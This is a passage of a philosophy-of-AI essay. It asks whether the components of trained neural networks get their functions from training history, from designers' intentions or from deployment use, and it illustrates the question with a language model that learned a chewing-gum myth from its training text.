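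Suppose a pathway responds to curves, which helps the network detect ears, which helps it classify cats correctly, which lowers the loss. The pathway also makes the computer use electricity. Millikan's rule excludes that effect, because using electricity isn't how the program lowers the loss. But the other effects are all links in one chain, and the rule doesn't pick out one of them as the pathway's function. The chameleon's pattern also has several such effects, since it hides the animal and thereby saves it from being eaten, but there we can accept them all as functions. With the pathway we have to choose if we want to know whether responding to a curved handle is a mistake, because it is a mistake only if the pathway's function is to detect ears rather than curves.

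It is also unclear where the chain ends. A network that repeats the labellers' mistakes is working properly if the program is only for fitting the labels, but failing if the program is for producing a network that recognises cats. The calculations in training are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what people wanted or from why they kept using the program.

### What engineers don't know

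It is hard to base the functions of a trained network's parts on what people wanted. A watchmaker puts a spring in a watch because she believes it will drive the hands, and this seems to give the spring its function. An engineer who trains a network usually has no such belief about any pathway in it. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman's 2024 paper "Do opaque algorithms have functions?" concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

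This argument is strong if a part can get a function only from a belief about that part. By itself, it doesn't count against etiological functions, which depend on how a part came to be there. Hearts had functions long before anyone knew what hearts did. It also doesn't clearly count against derived functions, since a bee's dance can be for sending other bees southeast even if the bee has no theory of dancing.

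*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects Hurshman's conclusion but keeps the appeal to intentions. It defines two kinds of *deployment function*:

- A *system* has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A *component* has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

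The second definition doesn't require anyone to know that the component exists. The paper's example is Roman marine concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. A 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues traced this to minerals in the concrete that form plate-like structures that resist fracture. According to the paper, the minerals had the function of forming these plates because the Romans wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, even though they didn't know the plates existed.

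The paper then sets three requirements for a theory of the functions that determine what a network's inner states represent:

- *Normativity*: a component must be able to malfunction. On Cummins's account, a component that stops contributing merely plays a different causal role.
- *Misrepresentation*: a component that is supposed to carry information about something must be able to get it wrong.
- *Explanatory relevance*: the functions must help with what researchers are trying to explain.

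The paper accepts that etiological functions meet the first two requirements but denies that they meet the third. Researchers look inside networks to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. They mostly want to know how a component helps with the tasks people now use the model for, so the paper concludes that training history is the wrong basis for assigning functions.

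Some research practice fits this description. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explaining the behaviour of AI systems, also starts with what a whole network is supposed to do and then turns to what each component contributes. But many such explanations would be just as useful if they used only functions in Cummins's sense, so the practice doesn't show that researchers need deployment functions.

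The first requirement is also hard to meet. Under the definition, a component has a function if it contributes to the system's purpose, and a broken component doesn't contribute. The paper describes malfunction as failing to make a "characteristic contribution", but this requires a standard for what is characteristic. The standard could be what the component did last week, or what the same component does in other copies of the model. Both are reasonable, but the first reintroduces history, though not the history of training. Neither helps with a component that has never worked in any copy, such as the stuck unit.

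Letting use create functions also has odd results. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters gives it the function of writing them. A pathway that makes the model refuse then obstructs that function while serving another that the developer gave the model. One could accept this, since people often put tools to conflicting uses, but one would also have to accept that a component's function can change without any change in the network.

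A more traditional appeal to designers avoids this. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a language model has a proper function intended by its designers, which is to give true sentences relevant to people's queries. The paper compares the model to a thermostat, whose display can state a truth about the temperature although the thermostat has no intentions. On this view origins still matter, so an accidental duplicate of a language model would not be stating truths. On the deployment account, the duplicate would have functions as soon as someone used it to answer questions.

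### Seven years of chewing gum

The two approaches disagree most clearly when a network learns one task and people use it for another. Suppose a company trains a network only to predict text and then deploys it to answer questions truthfully. In the training text, 70% of the passages about swallowed chewing gum repeat the myth that it stays in the stomach for seven years, and the other 30% correctly say it stays for a few days. One pathway in the network supplies the answer to questions about swallowed gum.

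Training pushes that pathway to match the text. If it gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3, the average loss on these passages is about 0.61. If it gave the truth a probability of 0.99 and the myth 0.01, the average loss would be about 3.23. So the pathway learns to favour the myth, and the deployed system usually tells people that gum stays inside them for seven years. Now suppose that an engineer alters the pathway so that it gives the truth a probability of 0.99:

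| Pathway | If its function comes from training | If its function comes from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| As trained, favours the myth | Works properly | Malfunctions |
| As altered, favours the truth | Malfunctions | Works properly |

The third column depends on how we describe the pathway's contribution. If the pathway helps the system by supplying facts about digestion, it malfunctions when it supplies the myth about chewing gum. But perhaps it helps to answer many questions by recalling what people usually write, which is usually true. In that case it does the same thing for chewing gum as for everything else, so it does not malfunction, although the system fails to answer truthfully. The deployment account therefore also leaves it unclear which of a component's effects is its function, even when we know what the system is for.

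Someone who takes the pathway's function from its training can reply that a microphone isn't broken when it transmits a lie. The pathway does what it is there to do, and the mistake was to use it for something else. The company therefore needs to change what training produced, whereas repairing damage would only restore it. The training history also helps researchers predict failures, which is one of the aims the deployment account itself attributes to them. The system will probably go wrong where most writers are wrong, rather than at random.

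A defender of deployment functions could answer that researchers can discover this by testing the finished network on common myths, without knowing its training history. That is true, so prediction doesn't require the history. But the history is still relevant, because knowing it can help researchers choose which tests to run.

An etiologist who relies on derived functions does not need to defend the myth. If the company trained the network *in order to* sell truthful answers, then it produced the network as a means to giving them, and the network has that function even though the loss rewarded something else. This conclusion agrees with the deployment account. If the company had wanted only a text predictor, and a second company had later used it to answer questions, the network would not have this derived function, because nobody produced it to give truthful answers.

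Further training could also make the two columns of the table agree. If the company fine-tuned the network with raters who knew about digestion, training would favour the truth as well.
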